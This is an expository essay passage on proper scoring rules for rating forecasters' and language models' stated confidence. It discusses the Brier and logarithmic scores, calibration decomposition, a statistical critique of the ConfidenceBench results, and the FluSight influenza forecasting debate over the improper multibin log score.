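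Suppose two models give the same 100 answers, and 70 are right. The first model states 70% confidence every time, and the second states 100%. Under the linear score, which is the absolute error of the stated probability, the first model loses 0.3 on each of the 70 right answers and 0.7 on each of the 30 wrong ones, for an average of 0.42. The second model loses nothing on the right answers and 1 on each wrong answer, for an average of 0.30, so the linear score favors the overconfident model.

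Under the Brier score, the first model averages 0.21 and the second 0.30, so the order is reversed. This reversal doesn't require either model to use the scoring rule, and it would occur even if the same forecasts came from a lookup table.

When answers are right only 40% of the time, the linear score errs in the other direction. A model that states 0% gets 0.40, a better score than the 0.48 for a model that correctly states 40%. Influenza forecasters later argued over whether such a fault does any harm if the score is introduced only after the forecasts are submitted.

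### What the excess score measures

With real frequencies, the excess score becomes a distance from the truth. For the Brier score it is (p − q)², the squared distance between the stated and the true probability. For the logarithmic score it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is known as the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. In information theory, this is the average extra length of a message that reports the outcomes in a code designed for p when they really follow q. The following excess scores are for answers that are right 70% of the time.

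| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.78 | −0.12 |
| 100% | 0.09 | infinite | −0.12 |

The negative numbers in the last column make the linear score improper and prevent us from reading it as a distance. The two proper scores measure distance differently. Under the Brier score, 50% and 90% are equally far from 70%, while under the logarithmic score 90% is almost twice as far away as 50%. The logarithmic score's distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, isn't symmetric either. It is 0.15 when the model states 90% and the truth is 70%, but 0.12 when the model states 70% and the truth is 90%.

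This gives the score a meaning regardless of what produced the report. A model might report 90% because it believes that figure, because people who write about the subject tend to sound sure, or because a software bug prints 90 every time. In each case the report is 20 percentage points from the true probability, and the excess Brier score is 0.04.

The "true probability" of a right answer, however, depends on how we describe the question. Suppose the hundred questions above consist of fifty easy ones, where the models got 90% right, and fifty hard ones, where they got 50% right. The overall rate is still 70%. But a model that stated 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones would average a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the model that always stated 70%. The model that always stated 70% therefore has an excess score of zero if we ignore difficulty and 0.04 if we account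 for it. If we described each question and answer completely, every true probability would be 0 or 1, and the whole Brier score would be excess.

The choice of description matters even when researchers know how the data arose. Sun and colleagues set the true probabilities in their problems, from 2% to 98%, so they could measure the squared distance directly without assuming that the models' reports expressed real beliefs. The chance of a positive outcome depended on how many features a case had, not on which ones. But a model could also reasonably have looked only at past cases with exactly the same features, which gave somewhat different frequencies. When Sun and colleagues reanalyzed the same responses with those frequencies as the truth, the models' average loss from poor decisions fell by 18% in problems with three features and 25% in problems with five.

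Bröcker and Smith had good reason to be wary of "the" true probability, but a benchmark doesn't require a unique one. For any description of the questions, the frequencies under that description get the best average score among all reports that depend only on it.

### What a better score is worth to a user

A squared distance is abstract, but a theorem about decisions explains why a model's users should care whether its confidence was 0.04 or 0.02 from the truth in squared units.

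Suppose a user has to decide whether to rely on a model's answer. Relying on a wrong answer would lead to nine hours of repairs, and rejecting a right one would waste one hour. The user should rely on the answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%, just as a model that faces a penalty of 9 for wrong answers should answer only above that threshold. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can rescale them to add up to 1. A user with threshold t then loses t by relying on a wrong answer and 1 − t by rejecting a right one, and relies on the answer when the model's stated confidence is at least t.

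Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses of users like this one, with different thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) and *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) both credit this result to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). The Brier score is twice the integral of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and is the case already described in terms of bets. Here the user places the bets and the model only supplies a number.

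If an answer given with 70% confidence is wrong, its score of 0.49 comes from the users with thresholds up to 0.7, who relied on it. If it is right, its score of 0.09 comes from the users with higher thresholds, who rejected it.

The excess score has a similar interpretation. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. Users with thresholds below 0.7 correctly rely on the answers, and users with thresholds above 0.9 correctly reject them. The overconfidence harms only the users in between, who rely on answers they should reject. For a user with threshold t, the average loss is 0.3t from relying and 0.7(1 − t) from rejecting, so the mistake adds t − 0.7. The integral of this from 0.7 to 0.9 is 0.02, and doubling it gives the excess Brier score of 0.04.

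This also makes the objection to the linear score more concrete. Suppose again that two models are right 70% of the time, and one states 70% while the other states 100%. Users with thresholds up to 0.7 would rely on either model and do equally well with both. Users with thresholds between 0.7 and 1 would rely only on the model that states 100%, and would be worse off for it. Nobody is better off with the overconfident model, yet the linear score ranks it first. I think this is a stronger objection than inconsistency.

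### What equal weighting assumes

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight on a threshold as the chance that a user will face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by how much is at stake. Equal weights are exactly right when, for example, a ticket pays $2 if an answer is right and a seller picks its price at random between $0 and $2. A buyer who trusts a model's stated confidence, and buys whenever the price is below the ticket's expected value, will have an average avoidable loss equal to the model's Brier score in dollars.

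Real decisions are rarely spread so evenly. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5, so it suits users who need near certainty. In Levinstein's example, insurance is worth far more if the probability of a house fire is 1% than if it is 0.01%, but the Brier score would hardly differ between the two forecasts. However, the logarithmic score also gives weight to thresholds between one in a million and one in ten million, where the difference has no practical importance.

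*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a medical version of this objection. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would find plausible. A doctor might order a biopsy at a 5% or a 20% risk of cancer, but wouldn't wait for 90%. Flores and colleagues accept the point and average the losses only over the plausible range of thresholds.

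The restricted score is still proper but not strictly proper. If all thresholds lie between 5% and 20%, stated risks of 30% and 95% get the same score, because every doctor with a threshold in that range would act on both. Ordinary accuracy is the extreme case, with a single threshold at 50%. Weighting all thresholds equally makes the score sensitive to every error in the stated probability, but that includes errors that wouldn't change any decision its users are likely to make.

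The theorem also assumes that users take the stated confidence at face value and, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, set the best thresholds for their costs. Someone who has learned that a model's "90%" means 70% can treat it as 70% and lose nothing from the overconfidence. Flores and colleagues describe choosing the best threshold for a badly calibrated model as equivalent to recalibrating it. The excess score therefore measures the harm to users who trust the stated confidence, and can overstate the harm to users who have learned to correct for its errors.

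The theorem also does not cover decisions that the model makes itself. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast hail, using a reward that decreased with the squared distance between its stated probability and the true one. Training reduced the loss from acting on the stated probabilities by 0.125, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss. The loss from the model's own decisions fell by only 0.024 when they asked for those decisions in separate conversations, and by 0.111 when the model could see the probability it had just stated.

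### A parallel in epistemology

Philosophers have faced a similar problem about belief. In *epistemic utility theory*, they start from the idea that accuracy is good in a belief and try to work out which degrees of belief, or *credences*, are rational. This requires a measure of accuracy, and most of the theory's arguments work only if that measure is proper.

Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, sets aside the economists' use of scoring rules as penalties. In Joyce's account, a third party uses the score to evaluate someone's opinions, and the believer isn't trying to improve it. Joyce doubts that people choose their credences at all. A benchmarked model is in a similar position, except that a philosopher can score the credence itself, while a benchmark can only score what the model states.

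Joyce's case for proper measures adapts an argument by Allan Gibbard. Suppose someone has a credence of 70% in rain, and by the correct measure of accuracy, they should expect a credence of 100% to be more accurate. Then their own credence gives them a reason not to rely on it. Joyce compares this to believing "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Yet 70% is sometimes clearly the rational credence to have, so a measure that makes it self-defeating must be flawed.

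The argument rules out more than the linear score. Suppose the score is the gap between credence and truth raised to some power. Joyce shows that the second power, which gives the Brier score, is the only one under which people always expect their own credence to score best. With a power of 1.5, someone with a credence of 70% should expect 84% to score better. With a power of 3, they should expect 60% to score better. So squaring the gap isn't arbitrary, at least within this family of scores.

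Some philosophers reject the premise, including Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich, who have both defended absolute error as the right measure of accuracy. Levinstein thinks it is hard to justify properness by reflecting on accuracy alone. Two of the most familiar measures of distance, absolute error and straight-line distance, improve whenever credences move closer to the truth, but neither is proper. A defender of absolute error could say that Joyce's argument begs the question, because if absolute error is the right measure, then perhaps the credence of 70% should change rather than the measure.

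This reply has a serious drawback, as another of Levinstein's examples shows. An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. Whichever ball is drawn, a person with a credence of one third in each color has a total absolute error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a person with a credence of zero in each color has a total error of 1. The second person has the lower error despite being certain that the ball drawn will not be red, green or blue, which is impossible. Under the Brier score the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the first person has the lower error.

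Levinstein's own defense of proper measures is practical. Credences are valuable because people act on them, and by Schervish's theorem, the expected loss from acting on a credence is a proper score. This defense is enough for a benchmark, since people consult a model's confidence to decide what to do with its answers, though it won't satisfy philosophers who want accuracy to matter apart from its uses.

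### The exact guarantee

For a fixed set of answers, the expected Brier score is best when each confidence equals q, the true probability that the answer is right given some description of the question. Any other confidences based on that description do worse by their average squared distance from q. This guarantee only compares confidences in the same answers. An overconfident model can still score better than a perfectly calibrated one if its answers are right more often. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% scores 0.05, while one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21 (lower is better).

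The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a less accurate confidence can score better by chance, especially when there are few questions. On a single answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence beats stating 70% seven times out of ten, under any reasonable score. Bröcker and Smith consider it difficult, if not impossible, to evaluate a single forecast usefully. Smaller errors in confidence take more questions to detect. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 80% will beat one that states 70% whenever more than three quarters of the answers are right. The chance of this is about 11% with 100 questions and below 0.1% with 1,000.

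The guarantee also applies only to the population the questions came from. A model that always states 70% has no excess score on a benchmark where it gets 70% right. If its users ask harder questions and it gets half of them right, its excess score there is 0.04, and a model that always stated 50% would serve them better. Schervish distinguishes finding out who has forecast better in the past from deciding who will forecast better in the future, and warns that a method suited to one purpose may not suit the other. A benchmark score measures past performance, so using it to choose a model requires assuming that future questions will resemble the old ones.

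Finally, the report must not affect the event. Levinstein makes this assumption explicitly, and it holds for a coin toss, which will land the same way whatever anyone believes about it. It usually holds for a benchmark that records the answer before asking for a confidence. But suppose a company's software sends every answer with a confidence below 50% back for a second attempt, then grades the original confidence against the new answer. If a model stated 40% for its first attempts and the second attempts were right 80% of the time, its confidence would have an excess score of 0.16, even if exactly 40% of the first attempts were right.

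## Can a proper score tell which of two imperfect models is better?

Properness guarantees that reporting the true probability earns the best expected score. It does not determine how other reports rank against each other, and every benchmarked model's reports differ from the true probability. Suppose two models give the same answers, and 90% of them are right. Model A always states 99% confidence and model B always states 70%.

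| Model | Brier score | Brier excess | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, states 99% | 0.098 | 0.0081 | 0.470 | 0.144 |
| B, states 70% | 0.130 | 0.0400 | 0.441 | 0.116 |

The Brier score ranks A first and the logarithmic score ranks B first, although both rules are strictly proper. Scoring the models on more questions wouldn't remove the disagreement, because these are already expected scores.

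The Brier score penalizes each of A's confident errors twice as heavily as one of B's errors, while the logarithmic score penalizes it almost four times as heavily. The extra penalty under the logarithmic score is enough to outweigh what B loses by being too cautious on the 90% of answers that are right.

Which model a user should prefer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A leads to wrong decisions for users with thresholds between 90% and 99%, and B for those with thresholds between 70% and 90%. Suppose that rejecting a right answer wastes one hour. If relying on a wrong answer wastes four hours, the threshold is 80%, and the user loses an average of 0.4 hours per answer with A and 0.9 with B. If relying on a wrong answer wastes 19 hours, the threshold is 95%, and the user loses 1.9 hours with A and still 0.9 with B. The logarithmic score favors B because it gives much more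 weight to thresholds between 90% and 99% than to those between 70% and 90%.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, recommend first deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, then picking a proper rule that concentrates its weight around the corresponding threshold. In their data, rules built around the same threshold usually gave similar rankings, unless the threshold was extreme.

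### How often do proper rules disagree?

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) shows that, on a single answer with only two possible outcomes, these three rules rank any set of forecasts the same way, since each rewards a higher probability on what happened. Reversals like the one above come from averaging scores over many answers.

Different proper scoring rules can rank forecasters almost identically. Bickel rescored five years of Stanford exams in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four options per question. The rank correlation between total scores under the quadratic and logarithmic rules was 0.991, where 1 means identical rankings. But when Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events, the correlation between Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15. One person fell from third place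 to last because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong.

Ten people and 21 events make a small sample, but the choice of scoring rule also mattered in a larger comparison. The crowd's average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals under the Brier score, but only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which penalizes low probabilities for events that then happen.

Language models may well be closer to the second case than to the Stanford students, because they so often state extreme confidences. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and about 87% of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher.

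Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proposes that evaluators always report the logarithmic score, alongside any others they use. Du's main reason is that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while other scores can also depend on how the forecast divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. This matters little when an answer is simply right or wrong, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. The logarithmic score also has a practical problem, since a model that gives 100% to even one wrong answer has an infinite average score, however well it does on everything else.

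### When the choice of rule does not matter

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) gives conditions under which all proper rules agree on which of two forecasters is better. Both must use models of the correct form, with no error in the estimated parameters, and one must have all the information the other has. If any condition fails, which forecaster scores better can depend on the rule.

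The condition about information can fail even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Suppose models C and D give the same hundred answers, of which 70 are right. C assigns 90% confidence to half of them and 50% to the other half. D assigns 100% to a quarter and 60% to the rest. At each confidence level, the share of right answers equals the assigned confidence. C has the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.18, while D has the better logarithmic score, 0.505 against 0.509. C roughly separates the answers more likely to be right from those less likely, while D identifies a quarter that are certain to be right, and neither model has all of the other's information. A third model that always assigned 70% would have less information than either and would score worst under every strictly proper rule.

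Benchmarked models rarely meet these conditions. Most are miscalibrated, and each has information that the others lack. Bröcker adds in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that when forecasts are miscalibrated, even a clear advantage in information doesn't guarantee a better score, because a well-informed but overconfident forecaster can score worse than an uninformed but calibrated one. Patton concludes that evaluators should announce the exact scoring rule in advance, because asking for "the probability" is not specific enough.

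Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, found that fitting a flawed model to the announced rule often produces the best score under that rule, but not always. They simulated financial returns and fitted models that were wrong in different ways. When they fixed a model's average return at zero, the model could not shift toward extreme outcomes, and fitting it to a score for accuracy about extremes no longer gave the expected advantage on that score.

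### Should a report nearer the truth always score better?

Another response to the reversal is to require more of a scoring rule than properness. Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, calls a rule *effective* if the expected score always improves as the report gets closer to the truth by some measure of distance. The quadratic rule is effective. For right-or-wrong answers, its excess score is the squared gap between report and truth, so A, which is 9 percentage points off, must beat B, which is 20 points off. The logarithmic rule violates this ordering.

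Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, confirmed that the logarithmic rule is not effective but questioned whether this was a defect. Nau showed that Friedman's requirement adds a kind of transitivity to strict properness, rather than the guarantee it seems to offer that moving toward the truth never hurts. Because a distance is the same in both directions, an effective rule must keep its comparisons consistent across forecasters who hold different beliefs, and Nau found it hard to see why anyone's behavior should depend on this consistency.

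Nau's point is easy to check for right-or-wrong answers. If the truth is 90%, every strictly proper rule gives 95% a better expected score than 99%, and 80% a better one than 70%. The rules can rank two forecasts differently only when the forecasts lie on opposite sides of the truth, as with A and B. Whether 9 points too high is better than 20 points too low depends on the consequences of each error, so the distance in percentage points is not enough to decide.

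### Three parts of a Brier score

So far the competing models have given the same answers. On a real benchmark, each model grades its own answers, and this causes a bigger problem than the choice of scoring rule.

Suppose a model states confidence pₖ on a share nₖ of its answers, and a fraction aₖ of those are right. The average Brier score in that group is aₖ(1 − aₖ) + (pₖ − aₖ)². If ā is the model's overall accuracy, averaging over the groups gives

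Brier score = ā(1 − ā) − Σ nₖ(aₖ − ā)² + Σ nₖ(pₖ − aₖ)².

The first term is the *uncertainty*, the score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy. The second is the *resolution*, which measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Higher resolution improves the score. The third is the calibration error. For model C above, the three terms are 0.21, 0.04 and 0. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits this way, with other measures of uncertainty and distance in place of the squares.

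Weather forecasters in the same city predict the same events, so the uncertainty term in their Brier scores is the same and cancels when they are compared. But a language model's confidence is about whether its own answer is right, so its uncertainty term depends on its accuracy. One model can therefore have a much better Brier score than another despite much worse calibration. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.13, which is 0.09 for uncertainty plus 0.04 for miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24.

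The uncertainty term cancels when researchers compare different confidence signals on the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, after recalibration, on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), so its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). It looked well calibrated mostly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, which made it a poor guide to which answers to trust.

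Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that accuracy distorts both the Brier score and the ECE. If two models always state 100% confidence, the more accurate one does better on both. In 40 comparisons of pairs of models, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger advantage in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). They propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. With these adjustments, the model that had seemed better calibrated often came out worse.

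The adjustments also introduce a distortion. If a calibrated model states 90% and is right 90% of the time, reweighting its answers to match a model that is right 60% of the time makes it appear 30 points overconfident, even though users could have trusted its stated confidence. It seems safer to publish the three terms separately, although they are slightly inexact when confidences have to be binned. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the terms for stated confidence missed the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006.

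### What ConfidenceBench can resolve

*ConfidenceBench* has 200 multiple-choice questions, which its first author wrote by hand and keeps private. Four categories have fifty questions each: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling particular words from well-known texts, and "unknowable" facts such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put every question to 15 models three times. When a model refused to answer, usually to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, they picked an answer at random and recorded a confidence of 25%. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

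| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
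| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it has the lowest Brier score before rounding. By ECE, the volunteer was better calibrated than any model, and GPT-5 Standard was marginally ahead of Opus. The tie at the top also hides a difference. On a smoothed version of the ECE, Opus has an error of 0.059 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 0.115. Gemini makes up for this by being right more often.

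The published margins of error, 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini, cover only the variation in score between the three runs. They don't include the variation from which 200 questions were chosen for the test, which repeating the same questions can't reduce. If the squared error on individual questions has a standard deviation of about 0.2, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.2/√200 = 0.014, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.028. A standard deviation of 0.2 is reasonable for the leaders. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so with an average of 0.103 their standard deviation can't exceed 0.30. For the overconfident models at the bottom, 0.2 is probably too low.

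If two such scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.020, so a gap must be about 0.039 to be statistically significant. The test therefore can't distinguish the two leaders from GPT-5 Low, at 0.141, or show that more reasoning effort improved GPT-5's score. It does distinguish the leaders from Claude Opus 4.5 and every model below it. The leaders are also clearly better than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing randomly among four options and stating 25%. Of the five models that scored worse than this baseline, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are clearly worse, and Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.191, is indistinguishable from it.

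Two models scored 0.002 better than the volunteer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest from this that such models can match or exceed the human baseline. Detecting a gap that small between independent scores would take about 77,000 questions, and the result would still be about only one person.

A paired comparison makes better use of the same data. All the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Researchers can remove this shared difficulty by subtracting one model's squared error from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. If the errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference shrinks from 0.020 to 0.020 × √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, a gap of about 0.018 would be two standard errors, and that is roughly the gap between the leaders and GPT-5 High. ffrench-Constant and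 colleagues could publish each model's score on each question without revealing the questions.

### Choosing a baseline

Meteorologists call a score *equitable* if it gives all forecasts that contain no information the same score, so that anything better demonstrates skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score for yes-or-no events can be equitable, at least if it averages separate scores for each forecast, so different random baselines can get different scores.

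No proper rule can give the same expected score to every constant confidence. Let L₀(p) and L₁(p) be the losses from stating p when an answer is wrong and when it is right. If a share ā of answers is right, always stating p has an expected score of (1 − ā)L₀(p) + āL₁(p). For this to be the same at every p, the ratio of the slopes of L₀ and L₁ must be −ā/(1 − ā) everywhere. Properness requires the ratio at each p to be −p/(1 − p), which changes with p, so no rule can satisfy both. If 70% of answers are right, for example, always stating 70% gets a better Brier score than always stating 50% or 100%, though none of these helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

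Jolliffe and Stephenson think properness matters more than equitability, which they would give up. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best score that any uninformative forecast could get. For a benchmarked model, that is the uncertainty term, the score it would get by stating its own accuracy on every question. The 0.1875 threshold is too easy for an accurate model and too hard for an inaccurate one. A model that is right 85% of the time beats it easily by stating 85% on every question, while a calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores much worse than the threshold.

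The top three in *ConfidenceBench* compare differently once their accuracy is taken into account. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.143 by always stating its accuracy, 82.7%, as its confidence, so varying its confidence from question to question improved its score by 0.040. The improvement was 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.103 for the volunteer, and 0.029 for Claude Opus 4.1, which did slightly worse than the random baseline. The volunteer's confidences therefore seem to have been the most informative of the top three, although the lead over Opus 4.6 is not much larger than the standard error of a difference between two scores.

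## Is an improper score harmless if it is used only after the fact?

Grading finished models with a benchmark is like choosing a score after all the forecasts are in. The score can no longer affect the forecasts, so an improper one might seem harmless. Epidemiologists have argued about whether it is since 2019, first over a competition to forecast influenza and then over forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The influenza competition used logarithmic scores without the usual minus sign, so they are never above zero and higher is better.

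### Credit for near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the competition, called FluSight, since the 2013/14 season. In the seasons at issue, teams forecast seven quantities every week. Four were the percentages of outpatient visits with influenza-like symptoms one, two, three and four weeks later. The others were the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the percentage at the peak. For each quantity, teams divided their probability among bins, which were one week wide for timing and 0.1 percentage points wide for percentages.

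The ordinary logarithmic score depends only on the probability in the bin that contains the outcome. Through 2018/19, the CDC used a *multibin logarithmic score*, which adds the probability in nearby bins before taking the logarithm. For timing, it counts the right week and one week on either side. For percentages, it counts the right bin and five on either side, so probability within about half a percentage point of the outcome counts as much as probability in the right bin.

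In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, Bracher (2019) reports two arguments for this design. Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who used the score to compare influenza models, argued that it measures "accuracy of practical significance". The second argument is that the score is less sensitive to the CDC's later corrections of its data. If a correction moves the outcome to the next bin, the ordinary score depends on a different bin's probability, but the multibin score keeps ten of its eleven bins.

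The multibin score is also easier to interpret. An average of −0.30 means that a forecast typically gave about 74% to the range that counted as close enough, since e^−0.30 is 0.74. If the forecast spread that 74% evenly over eleven bins, the right bin got less than 7%. The ordinary score would then be −2.70, which a health official could easily mistake for a failure.

### Bracher's objection

Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5, and reports that. If it comes in week 4, all the probability lies within a week of the outcome, and the score is ln 1 = 0. If it comes in week 3, only the probability on weeks 3 and 4 counts, and the score is ln(2/3) = −0.405. Week 5 gives the same result, so the expected score is −0.270. A forecaster who instead claims to be certain of week 4 scores 0 in all three cases, which is better than the honest report if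 the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and equal to it if the peak comes in week 4.

Bracher shows that the multibin score is the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. The blurring replaces the probability in each bin with the average over that bin and its neighbors. Since the ordinary score is proper, forecasters do best when the blurred version of their report matches their belief as closely as possible, so they have to submit a forecast narrower than what they believe.

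The best report can give no probability to the most likely outcome. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster gives the peak a 60% chance of coming in week 2, 20% in week 3, 12.5% in week 4, and the remaining 7.5% in weeks 5 and 6. The best report puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2. It raises the expected score from −0.417 to −0.256.

Bracher then applied this strategy to national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. The method needed only the submitted forecasts and the scoring formula, not the outcomes. The distorted versions scored better than the originals on all seven targets.

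| Target | Original forecasts | Distorted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week of onset | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Week of peak | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The distorted forecasts for the one-week-ahead percentages consisted of spikes with gaps between them. Bracher thought such forecasts were unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

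### The organizers' side

Reich and colleagues replied the same year, arguing from what makes a score useful in public health. They said that officials reading an evaluation want to know how often the forecasts were close enough to act on, and that the multibin score reflects this better than the probability assigned to a bin a tenth of a point wide.

Another possible defense is that nobody had exploited the flaw. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the score could tempt teams to alter their forecasts but reports that the teams in the network had not done so. Most of the network's individual models had been fitted to the ordinary score. Bracher also strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose, and worried more that teams might do so by accident when tuning their models.

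This is a good answer to an objection about incentives, but Bracher's first example doesn't need a dishonest forecaster. Suppose that over many seasons the peak falls equally often in weeks 3, 4 and 5. One team reports those frequencies, and another is sincerely and wrongly certain of week 4 every time. The second team gets the better average score, even if the evaluator invents the score years later. Bröcker and Smith objected to this inconsistency, which applies equally to software that cannot hedge. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* requires a proper score for comparing automatic surveillance methods, and uses the linear score to show why.

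The choice of score also affected some of the rankings. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (Osthus, 2022), by a co-author of Reich's reply, compares all the 2018/19 entries with Inferno, a model developed afterwards. Dante won that season's national and regional contest and would have won it under the ordinary score too. It also won the contest for individual states under the multibin score, but would have come second under the ordinary one. Inferno would have placed second in both contests under the multibin score. Under the ordinary score, it would have placed fourth in the national and regional contest and third in the state contest.

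So the two scores mostly rated the same models as good, but sometimes ranked different models first. The changes in rank don't measure the harm caused by using an improper score, because two proper scores can also rank imperfect forecasts differently.

### What the competition did next

FluSight switched to the ordinary logarithmic score in 2019/20. In *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) attribute the change to Bracher's letter and the response to it. They still used the eleven-bin version for most of their analysis of the three seasons before the change, to match how the competition had scored those seasons.

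To avoid infinite scores, the CDC's new rule replaced anything below −10 with −10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021) points out that this makes the new rule improper too. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should report zero for any outcome that seems less likely than about 1 in 8,100 and move that probability to other outcomes. With about 130 bins, this could affect at most 1.6% of the total probability, so it matters much less than the multibin score's flaw.

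Bracher and Reich wrote that paper with Evan Ray and Tilmann Gneiting. It sets out the *weighted interval score*, which evaluates a predicted median and a set of ranges, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The score penalizes each range for its width and for how far it misses the outcome. It is proper, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) uses it for the competition's new target, hospital admissions. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithmic score for the earlier seasons and a version of the weighted interval score for the later ones.

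The weighted interval score also gives credit for near misses, as the organizers had wanted, so rewarding closeness doesn't require an improper score. It approximates a score that, for timing, adds up the Brier scores for a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the peak will have come by week 3, by week 4, and so on. In Bracher's first example, where lower is better, the honest report has an expected score of 0.44, while falsely claiming certainty of week 4 has 0.67. A forecaster who was certain of week 4 scores 1 if the peak comes in week 5 and 2 if it comes in week 6.

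### A score intended only for looking back

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, thought the weighted interval score still left something out. It is measured in the units of the forecast, so an error of 50 patients counts the same in a small hospital as in a large one. It also keeps getting worse as a forecast moves further from the truth, even if the forecast was already too far off to be useful.

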